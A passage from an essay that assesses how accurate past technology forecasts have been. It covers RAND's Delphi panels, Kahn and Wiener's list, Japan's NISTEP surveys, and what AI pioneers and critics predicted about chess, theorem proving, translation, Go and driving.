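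Physical law rules out two of the science panel's 31 items, or 6%. The share is probably lower for most expert lists, since the science panel had the most speculative task. The science, automation, space and weapons panels together produced 136 entries, some of them duplicates. Only one more entry, an anti-gravity drive for spacecraft, clearly belongs in the same category, bringing the total to three, or about 2%.

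### Missed dates and distant dates

Many of the 15 absent or barred technologies are not missed forecasts, because the panel did not expect them by now. The panel gave 20 of its 31 items a median date of 2000 or earlier. Of those 20, ten have arrived, five have partly arrived and five are absent. Of the 11 items with later dates, one has partly arrived and none has fully arrived. The panel was therefore good at judging which breakthroughs were closer.

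The survey also allows a rough test of the panel's confidence. For many items, the experts gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of arrival and the year by which they saw a 90% chance. The 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. For fusion power, the 50% year was 1986, 22 years after the survey, which puts the 90% year at about 2004. By 2026, 62 years after the survey, the 90% year should have passed for every item with a 50% year before about 1998.

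That covers the first 18 items. If the panel's confidence had been justified, about 16 of them should exist. Nine do, or 14 if partial arrivals count. Fourteen is a reasonable result, because a panel with well-calibrated confidence would miss four or more out of 18 about one time in ten, assuming that the items are independent. Nine would show clear overconfidence. Whether the panel was overconfident therefore depends on how strictly one reads phrases such as "socially widely accepted".

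Agreement among the experts did not reliably mean they were right. The space panel's forecasts for the following 15 years were remarkably close together, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable of existing programmes. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, but the panel also expected a permanent lunar base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. Nobody has set foot on the Moon since 1972, and nobody has been to Mars. Rockets could already reach the Moon, so there is no lunar base mainly because governments stopped paying for it.

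### Translating machines and IQ tests

The automation panel produced 25 items of its own. It predicted a language translator with correct grammar between 1974 and 1979, decades before machine translation was good enough for everyday use. It also expected a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 by 1990, but no machine came close by then.

For the IQ forecast, Gordon and Helmer originally asked when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They replaced this question with the IQ test in the third questionnaire, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth, they explained that the machine need only respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

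The experts agreed more closely when the question named a precise test, but the test also changed what they were forecasting. A machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth, so an expert could answer "1990" to one question and "never" to the other without contradiction. Forecasts of AGI also depend on the chosen test.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

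Herman Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, a research group, in 1961. His book with Wiener, *The Year 2000*, listed 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Unlike the RAND survey, the list gave every item the same deadline.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored it soon after the deadline had passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the procedure. Eight judges with experience in science and industry independently graded each forecast from 1 to 5:

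| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A remarkable prediction that has come true |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that has come true |
| 3 | Not Yet | It might still happen |
| 4 | Oops | Just wrong |
| 5 | What? | Hard to see what the forecasters were thinking |

Albright averaged the eight grades and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

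This rule can give odd results because it mixes how impressive a forecast was with whether it came true. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, it would fail with an average of about 2.4, even though most judges thought it had come true. If four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it would pass with an average of exactly 2, even though half thought it had not happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranked grades is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

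The judges also disagreed a good deal about how many forecasts had come true, so a realization rate from a list like this depends heavily on the scorer. They agreed most on plain statements, such as television broadcasts from satellites straight to people's homes, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 of the same 100 forecasts as having happened by 2000, less than half of Albright's figure.

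### Why forecasts about computers did better

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were in or close to that field: business use of computers, satellite broadcasting, and cheap high-capacity communication that might use "light pipes", a fair description of optical fibre. The fourth was the spread of lasers. The four worst-rated forecasts were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive missile defence.

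Forecasts about computers and communication raise the average, so fewer than 45% of the others were correct. If they had made up 15 of the 100 forecasts, for example, 12 of them would have been correct, but only 33 of the other 85 (39%).

Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing equipment was steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Lower costs let more people experiment with it, and their work lowered costs further. Forecasters had no comparable trend to extend for human hibernation.

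The British economist John Kay had made a similar argument in *the future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998). He argued that Kahn and Wiener expected too much because they assumed that materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would keep advancing at their earlier pace. He thought this method would have led to an underestimate only in electronics. The unfulfilled forecasts he listed included undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities.

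AGI would be a computing technology, but that alone is not a reason to apply the field's 20% failure rate to it. The successful forecasts were mostly for more of something that already existed in 1967, such as computers in offices. Albright's explanation supports optimism only about technologies that can be expected from a measured trend.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much more confident in their list than a score of 45% warrants. They wrote that, for each item, one could find a responsible person who would argue that it was very likely before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. If they had thought each item about as likely as not, 45% would be a good score.

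On Muehlhauser's simpler reading, Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the 100 forecasts to come true. With only 45 correct, that would be extreme overconfidence. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question are usually right 70–80% of the time. On his milder reading, Kahn and Wiener agreed that 90–95% of the items had "a great likelihood", which might mean anything from 65% to 90%.

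He prefers the simpler reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If all 100 items on the main list were likelier than every item on this one, each must have had a probability above 83%.

This argument assumes that the two lists did not overlap, and Kahn and Wiener were probably not that exact. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they still look overconfident on the milder reading. If they agreed with 90 of the estimates and gave each of those items only a 65% chance, they should have expected at least 58 or 59 successes. At 83%, they should have expected at least 75. These totals exceed Albright's count of 45 by a modest to very large margin,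 and Rantanen's count of 20 by a very large margin on any reading.

Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the same 100 probabilities. So we can tell that Kahn and Wiener were too confident, but not whether they forecast worse than their contemporaries.

### What has arrived since 2000

The 55% of forecasts that failed Albright's test had not come true by about 2000, but some might still do so. His grading scale used a grade of 3, "not yet", to separate these from forecasts that were simply wrong. The 45% figure omits this distinction, because forecasts with average grades of 3 and 5 both count as inaccurate.

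Some technologies on Kahn and Wiener's list have made great progress since then. They predicted "relatively effective appetite and weight control", and semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite, went on sale in the United States for weight loss in 2021. They also predicted new power sources for ground transport, including the storage battery, and battery cars now make up a large share of new cars sold worldwide. A scorer today would probably mark both predictions as correct.

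Two of the ten technologies on the RAND list that exist today also arrived, or began to work well, only after 2000. Automated translators existed in 2000 but made constant mistakes. Regulators first approved Casgevy, the gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, in 2023. A strict scorer in 2000 would have counted eight technologies instead of ten, or 26% of the list instead of 32%.

Some technologies with low grades did work. The United States and the Soviet Union both dug craters with nuclear explosives in the 1960s, so nuclear excavation passed the demonstration test before both countries abandoned it. Missile defence, by contrast, has advanced. Ground-based interceptors have stopped many ballistic missiles in the Middle East in recent years, but each one can cost millions of dollars, so "inexpensive" is still wrong. Kay wrote in 1998 that automated grocery stores were feasible but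 that nobody wanted them. Amazon opened shops without cashiers to the public in 2018 and later closed many of them, which suggests that he was largely right about demand.

Checking a list after a longer wait should therefore give a higher score. In 1968 the Foreign Policy Association, an American educational body, published a book of forecasts for 2018. The historian Jill Lepore reviewed it fifty years later, by which time its forecasts had had 17 more years to come true than Kahn and Wiener's had by 2000. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) reports her conclusion that most of the machines people expected had been invented, but that most had very different consequences from those anticipated. Lepore didn't score the forecasts one by one, so her "most" can't be compared directly with Albright's 45%. Japan's government has repeated large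 Delphi surveys since 1971, so forecasts can be followed for decades.

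## Japan's fifty-year record of forecast technologies

About every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked experts which technologies will arrive over the next thirty years, and when. Panels of specialists have later checked the old lists to see which of the technologies exist. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reviewed the first five surveys. At the time, Japan was the only country with an unbroken series of this kind. Those five surveys contain 4,320 topics, some repeated from one survey to the next, compared with 100 on Kahn and Wiener's list and 31 from RAND's science panel.

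### How the panels grade a forecast

Each topic is a short forecast, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". The experts answer a Delphi questionnaire in two rounds, and the median answer becomes the forecast date. A total of 2,385 people completed both rounds of the survey conducted in 1991 and published in 1992. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research body, has run that survey and every one since. The twelfth, for which NISTEP sent questionnaires in 2024, has about 836 topics and covers the period to 2055.

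The panels that check old surveys grade each topic as fully realized, partly realized or not realized. A topic is fully realized if everything it describes exists, and partly realized if only some of it exists or if whether it exists depends on how the wording is read. The panels ignore the forecast date because they often can't tell what year a technology arrived. A technology forecast for 1985 that appeared in 2008 therefore counts as realized in a 2009 check.

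NISTEP first checks each survey nearly twenty years after it was conducted, and rechecks the older surveys at the same time. In 2009, twelve panels graded topics from all five surveys under review. They settled each grade by discussion, according to the Japanese version of Yokoo's article.

### Results after about twenty years

The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, compares the first checks in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*.

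| Survey | Topics | Year of first check | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics fully realized fell at every check, from 28% to 10%. The institute attributes the decline partly to a change in the topics. Short-range topics, roughly those expected within ten years, made up 24.2% of the 1971 survey but only 1.7% of the 1992 one. Topics about widespread use rose from 19% to 27%, and panels often grade these as partly realized because it is hard to say when a technology has spread far enough.

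The loss of short-range topics may not explain the whole fall. If half of the short-range topics in the 1971 survey came fully true, the rate among the other topics would be about 21%, still twice the rate for 1992.

The 1971 result is also worse than it looks, because the assessors graded only 530 of the 644 topics. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* explains that they graded topics expected by about 1991, and later ones only if they had already arrived. The 114 topics they left out had therefore not arrived. Counting them raises the unrealized share from 36% to 47%.

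The success rate for the 1992 survey is 10% if only fully realized forecasts count, and 68% if partly realized ones count too. Some of the partial grades were generous. The experts had expected AI that imitates the brain's thought processes in 2017, and the panel judged it partly realized by the end of 2009, three years before neural networks learned to label the ImageNet photographs. The panel gave the same grade to tourist flights around the Earth, which only a handful of very rich people had taken, and to a forecast that human efforts would help balance the planet's heat budget, although greenhouse gases were still building up. The 13 topics from this survey that Yokoo lists as arriving more than five years early were all only partly realized.

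However, some of the missing 32% were not yet due when the panel graded them. The experts had expected about 80% of the topics to arrive between 2001 and 2010, and others later.

### Whether the missing 30% will ever arrive

In 2009 the panels judged about 70% of the topics from the five surveys to be at least partly realized. Yokoo reports that the share fully realized increases with time, but that the 30% not even partly realized does not shrink. Yokoo infers that these topics either could not be realized within a few decades or had lost their meaning. If so, most of the technologies that have not arrived never will, which affects any base rate. But this inference conflicts with the lists from the 1960s, which include several technologies that arrived only after 2000.

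Simple arithmetic gives Yokoo some support. When the four surveys from 1971 to 1987 were first checked, an average of 27% of their graded topics were missing, or 30% with the 114 omitted topics included. If 30% of all 4,320 topics were missing in 2009, and 32% of those from 1992, then about 29% of the topics in the four older surveys were still missing. Another five to twenty years had made almost no net difference.

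But "about 70%" is rounded, and the Institute for Future Engineering describes the same result as about two-thirds in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). With two-thirds, the missing share in the older surveys would be 34% instead of 29%, which means it would have risen. If the figure for all five surveys was actually 72%, the missing share would be 27%. The published numbers are too coarse to show a decline of a few percentage points.

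The average may also hide larger changes in opposite directions. If about 30% of each survey's topics were missing in 2009, the share for the 1971 survey would have fallen from 47%, meaning many technologies had arrived late. The share for the 1977 survey would have nearly doubled, from 16%. Technologies occasionally disappear, as Concorde did, but not often enough to explain that increase, so the later judges must have been stricter.

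If the judges change between checks, the share of unrealized topics can appear constant even when it is shrinking. For example, 30 of 100 topics might be unrealized at the first check. Over the next fifteen years, ten of those 30 might be realized while a stricter panel downgrades ten of the other 70 from "partly realized" to "not realized". The count of unrealized topics would still be 30.

Grades could be inconsistent even within one check. The 1971 and 1977 surveys included a system to keep traffic flowing smoothly in cities of over a million people, which was graded unrealized in 2009. A very similar topic in the 1982 survey was harder to meet because it required widespread use in cities of over half a million, yet it was graded partly realized in the same check.

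Some topics did become irrelevant. The surveys of 1987 and 1992 forecast large amorphous silicon solar cells that would turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, and the topic stayed in every survey until 2005. In 2010 NISTEP stopped specifying amorphous silicon and asked instead about cheap, large thin-film cells with an efficiency of at least 20%. Nobody has produced the cells originally forecast, and probably nobody will, but ordinary crystalline silicon panels now exceed 20%, so people have the efficiency they wanted.

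### The 2022 reassessment

In 2022 the Institute for Future Engineering checked 1,596 more topics for NISTEP. Of these, 1,065 came from the 2001 survey, 384 appeared only in the 1997 survey, and 147 were topics from the 1992 survey that panels had judged unrealized in 2009. About 70% were at least partly realized. Kurogi and Yokoo published NISTEP's full report, *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, in 2023.

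This time, researchers instead began by looking for press releases, news articles and other evidence that the technology described in a topic existed. Where the evidence was inconclusive, they sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts, and specialists then decided the final grades. The partial grade now explicitly covered topics that were badly defined but had been realized "to some extent".

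The 147 leftover topics affect the total, because they were on the list only because they had already failed once. The rate among the newer topics would be between about 67%, if all the leftover topics had arrived by 2022, and about 77%, if none had. So the newer topics did about as well as those of the 1980s, or slightly better.

The repeated 70% is good evidence of what a Japanese panel will find roughly twenty years after a survey, but poor evidence of what happens later, because most of the 1,596 topics were being checked for the first time. A proper test of Yokoo's claim would follow one set of unrealized topics for decades under the same grading rules. Until then, the safest conclusion is that late arrivals were rare enough for changes in grading to hide them, not that there were none.

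### Why forecasts failed

The panels also chose a reason for each topic they judged unrealized. Yokoo gives examples of all five.

| Reason | Unrealized topic | Expected year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | HIV vaccine | 2003 |
| Cost | Selective mining of deep-sea minerals | 2006 |
| Social problems | Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 2009 |
| Replaced by an alternative | Worldwide network of ISDN digital telephone lines | 2004 |
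| Low need | Programming computers by voice | 1996 |

Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and its share grew with each survey. Social problems and low need were more prominent in the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had more topics about ways of living. The experts in the 1992 survey had expected technical problems. Asked what might hold a topic back, they named technical constraints for 83% of topics, cost for 32% and a shortage of capital for 16%.

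The reasons varied considerably by field. In medicine and health care, technical difficulty explained more than 75% of the unrealized topics in all five surveys. In energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans, cost was also a major obstacle, and sometimes the main one. In these fields, somebody has to pay for a large physical object, such as a fusion power station or a supersonic airliner, before anyone can use it.

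In communications, engineers often solved the problem another way. Alternatives had replaced about 30% of the unrealized communications topics in the surveys of 1987 and 1992. (The English version of Yokoo's article applies this figure to all fields, but the Japanese original limits it to communications.) For example, the international ISDN network was meant to connect Japan's digital telephone lines automatically to those of almost every other country, but the internet now does a much better job of exchanging data with the rest of the world.

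Success rates also varied by field. Topics in the life sciences, health, safety and the environment were the most likely to be at least partly realized, while energy and transport did badly. Information technology had a high share of fully realized topics, which agrees with Albright's finding that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers were much better than their other forecasts. Topics that experts had expected soon or rated as important also did better than average.

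Some of these reasons are more permanent than others. If something better has replaced a technology, hardly anyone will go back and build the original. Low need may be temporary. The panels thought few people wanted to program by voice, but anyone can now dictate a request to an AI system that writes the code. Technical difficulty is the hardest reason to interpret, because the same label covers problems that researchers will solve in five years and ones they will never solve.

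### Cancer metastasis and cloning

Metastasis is the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body. Experts have repeatedly expected a way to prevent it to be about fifteen to twenty years away. Some surveys listed the topic under both medicine and life science, and so produced two forecast dates.

| Survey | Expected year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 years |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 years |
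| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 years |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 years |
| 2010 | 2023 for a drug, 2032 for general use | 13 or 22 years |

The expected date for preventing cancer metastasis moved at least 14 years later between 1977 and 1992, much as the date for fusion power did in the 1990s. As of 2026, no drug prevents metastasis in general, although treatment after surgery lowers the risk that some cancers will return. A lenient panel might call the forecast partly realized.

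Cloning came sooner than experts expected. In 1971 they forecast that researchers would be able to produce genetically identical laboratory animals from somatic cells (body cells other than eggs and sperm) by 2000. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from such a cell, in February 1997. Shortly before the announcement, NISTEP had sent out the questionnaire for its sixth survey. The experts who answered it expected cloning livestock from somatic cells to become practical in 2015.

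Those experts made their forecast closer to the event than the experts of 1971 did, but the date they gave was much further from it. Part of the gap arises because the 1997 topic required practical use, and one cloned sheep is only a demonstration. Yokoo also blames the Delphi method. A few experts may have seen that a breakthrough was near, but their answers would hardly affect the median. Yokoo suggests reading the 1971 date of 2000 to mean only that about half of the experts thought cloning was possible in the long run.

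Other advances also came sooner than expected. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics had expected dates after 2010, and the panel judged 29 of them at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo warns against feeling reassured by a distant forecast date in a field where a single discovery can change the outlook.

### Artificial intelligence in the surveys

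The surveys contain only topics that their organisers consider worth asking about, and interest in AI has risen and fallen. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), two NISTEP researchers, found 13 topics that mentioned AI in the 1987 survey and 14 in 1992, but only one in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth survey, published in 2025. A panel that checked only the 2010 list would have had no forecasts about AI by name to grade, although the field's fastest progress came soon after.

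Some of the older AI forecasts were fairly accurate. In 1997, experts expected that in 2013 software would defeat the Meijin, one of the top title-holders in the Japanese board game shogi (NISTEP, 2018). The program Ponanza did so in 2017. The twelfth survey includes a much broader topic, general-purpose AI at least as capable as human experts. If NISTEP keeps to its usual schedule, a panel will grade that forecast in the 2040s.

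## What AI pioneers promised and what critics called impossible

Japan's surveys combined the views of large groups, but much of the argument about AI has been between individuals. Some promised that machines would soon match people at a particular task, and others replied that machines never would. As with the famous errors of Newcomb and Rutherford, we can't use these claims to calculate an error rate. But both sides left statements that we can date, and the wording often shows where the reasoning went wrong.

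### Chess

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Simon had read the text aloud in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967.

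The two men had some evidence. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces passages in which they describe programs that found proofs in logic, played draughts fairly well and designed small electric motors. They also admitted that there were still very few such successes.

Their own chess program played poorly. RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess its work on AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten the program in 35 moves in October 1960. He added that no program could yet play even amateur chess, with two years left before the deadline.

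The writer Alvin Toffler later took this to mean that no computer would ever play amateur chess. By then MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had beaten Dreyfus. Dreyfus (1972) replied in *What Computers Can't Do* that he had described only the programs of 1965, and the original sentence supports him.

But Dreyfus did expect progress to stall. He accepted that a computer could in principle calculate every possible line of play. In practice there are far too many, so a program has to ignore most of them, and he thought choosing well which ones to consider depended on seeing the whole board as a master does. In 1972 he wrote that MacHack seemed to have stopped improving, as he expected of a digital computer.

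In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and this calculation took it much further than Dreyfus had expected. Simon and Newell had predicted the result, but it came 30 years later than they said it would. The Scottish chess master David Levy judged the timing better. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and lost to a computer in 1989.

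In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might get bored with chess and want to discuss poetry. This ruled out every specialised chess machine, whatever its method, and Deep Blue proved it wrong. When an earlier version of Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared the machine's success to flying without flapping wings.

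### New theorems

The forecast about theorems is harder to judge, because it depends on which theorems are important. Logic Theorist, a program that Simon and Newell wrote with J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, but people had already proved them all.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The proof compares the triangle with its mirror image. Both have the same two sides with the same angle between them, so they match exactly, and the base angles must be equal. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby mistakenly wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof, which Dreyfus traced to Pappus of Alexandria, who lived around AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but none did.

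Computers first contributed to new mathematics as assistants. Dreyfus's 1972 book describes Semi-Automated Mathematics, a program that solved an open problem in algebra while a mathematician chose its starting formulas and deleted unpromising ones. In 1976 a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases for the first correct proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. If that theorem counts as important, Simon and Newell's forecast came true 29 years late.

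Hardly anyone expected what happened in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast much faster progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

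In September 2026 OpenAI published what appears to be an AI-found solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd wrote in October that formal validation could take several years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

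The researchers' median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was off by roughly as much, but it was too early. Marcus had rejected a forecast but hadn't declared such proofs impossible. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't rule them out either, since it implies only that there is some truth each machine can't prove, which need not be this one.

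### Translation

The historian Hutchins dates the first proposals for translating machines to 1933, when inventors in France and Russia patented mechanical dictionaries. A dictionary lists a word's meanings, but a translator still has to choose between them. In 1949 the American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a computer could make that choice by examining enough of the words on either side.

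Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, disagreed. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a short story in which a boy finds his lost toy box, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." Here "pen" could mean a writing instrument or a playpen, but readers immediately choose the playpen because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Weaver's method can't determine the meaning from nearby words, since "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but use different meanings of "pen".

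Colleagues suggested giving the computer the missing facts. Bar-Hillel answered that the computer would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same.

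Bar-Hillel also warned that early progress was misleading. A Russian sentence of 20 words might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three meanings for each of the other four, only 81 translations remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). That eliminates nearly all the alternatives, but it is the easy part. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and thought a few per cent of it could never be done.

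Some people in the field agreed. Oettinger (1963), who had built an early mechanical dictionary, broadly accepted the critique and blamed overzealous promoters for raising hopes. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which American government agencies had set up, found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding fell sharply.

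ALPAC's judgment about the near future was broadly right for decades. Programs that learned from large collections of human translations became useful to the public in the 2000s, and neural networks greatly improved them from 2016. Current language models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, although nobody wrote an encyclopedia for them. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and the adjustments that improve those predictions also record a great deal about the world, including which objects fit inside others. Fortune (2026), in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2018 that such a system has a lot of linguistic knowledge that people didn't put there.

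Bar-Hillel had considered learning from data and thought little of it. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey that had his demonstration as an appendix, includes a critique of researchers who overestimated statistics.

Bar-Hillel claimed more than his argument supported. He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could find the right meaning of "pen", which covers every possible computer program, but his reasons concerned facts that programmers would have to supply. In the same paper he ruled out high-quality automatic translation only for the foreseeable future, and he was right. Two years later he went further, writing that the quality of unaided machine translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, even for technical texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). He also reported a view that the field needed a radical change of approach,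 which is roughly what happened.

Bar-Hillel's doubts about literature have held up better. He wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) that a translator of novels needs imagination and some creative ability. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up hope of any machine producing an acceptable translation of a real work of literature. Amazon began offering machine translation to self-published authors in November 2025, so some publishers and readers evidently find it acceptable. People still dispute whether it equals the work of a good literary translator.

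### Common sense

Dreyfus thought that Bar-Hillel's difficulty affected nearly everything people do. A gambler choosing a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that checked only a fixed list would sometimes miss the deciding fact. Adding rules for what is relevant doesn't solve the problem, because the program then needs more rules for when to apply them.

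In both 1965 and 1972, Dreyfus published a table that sorted intelligent activities by how well computers could handle them. He judged that computers could memorise nonsense syllables and play noughts and crosses, but could manage chess and Go only in part. He listed the suitable kind of program as "None" for activities that depend on unstated context, including translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns and guessing riddles.

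The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of this kind of understanding in 2011, based on an example that Terry Winograd had published in 1972. In the example, city councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and the reader has to decide who "they" are. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer changes from the councillors to the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% of such questions correctly, not far above guessing.

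By 2019, language models with some training on similar questions scored about 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accepted in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that machines had passed the test, but not that they had acquired common sense. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, describes a chatbot of the period that always lost at rock-paper-scissors because it chose first. When asked why it lost, the chatbot suggested that its opponent must be good at reading robot minds.

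Dreyfus's denial applied only to digital computers. He saw no reason in principle why people could not build an intelligent artificial body from parts sufficiently like human ones. But language models run on digital computers, so he was still wrong about translation and distorted patterns. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert had identified the weakness in Dreyfus's argument. In a reply reproduced in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none existed.

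Dreyfus's work was much better as a critique of the methods of the 1960s. Programmers never managed to write out common sense as a list of facts and rules. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished this approach from a rival one that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Today's models descend from the rival approach. In 1972 Hubert had briefly considered whether a computer might start like a child and learn to become intelligent. He said the question was beyond the techniques of the time, though he saw no reason to expect success.

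### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, some sceptics turned to the board game Go. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at the game. He pointed out that a beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

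In March 2016, 19 years later, Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Hut told the journalist who had quoted him that he had been "way off", according to an article reprinted in Deccan Herald. AlphaGo first learned from millions of moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. One of its neural networks suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program needed to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

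In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that chess programs needed something like a master's way of seeing promising and threatening areas of the board. AlphaGo's networks supplied roughly that for Go. Dreyfus had identified what was missing but doubted that a digital computer could provide it. Hut's remark was a guess about timing, based on programs that relied on search and hand-written rules, and made no claim about all machines.

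Mitchell objected at the time that AlphaGo could recognise only patterns on a Go board and could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules. She also noted that it needed millions of examples where a person needs a few. Both criticisms were fair. In late 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, shogi and Go without studying human games, but it still had to train separately for each.

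### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), a book about which jobs computers would take, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is hard to imagine discovering the rules that would reproduce the driver's behaviour. In March 2004, the best vehicle in a driverless desert race of about 140 miles covered just over seven.

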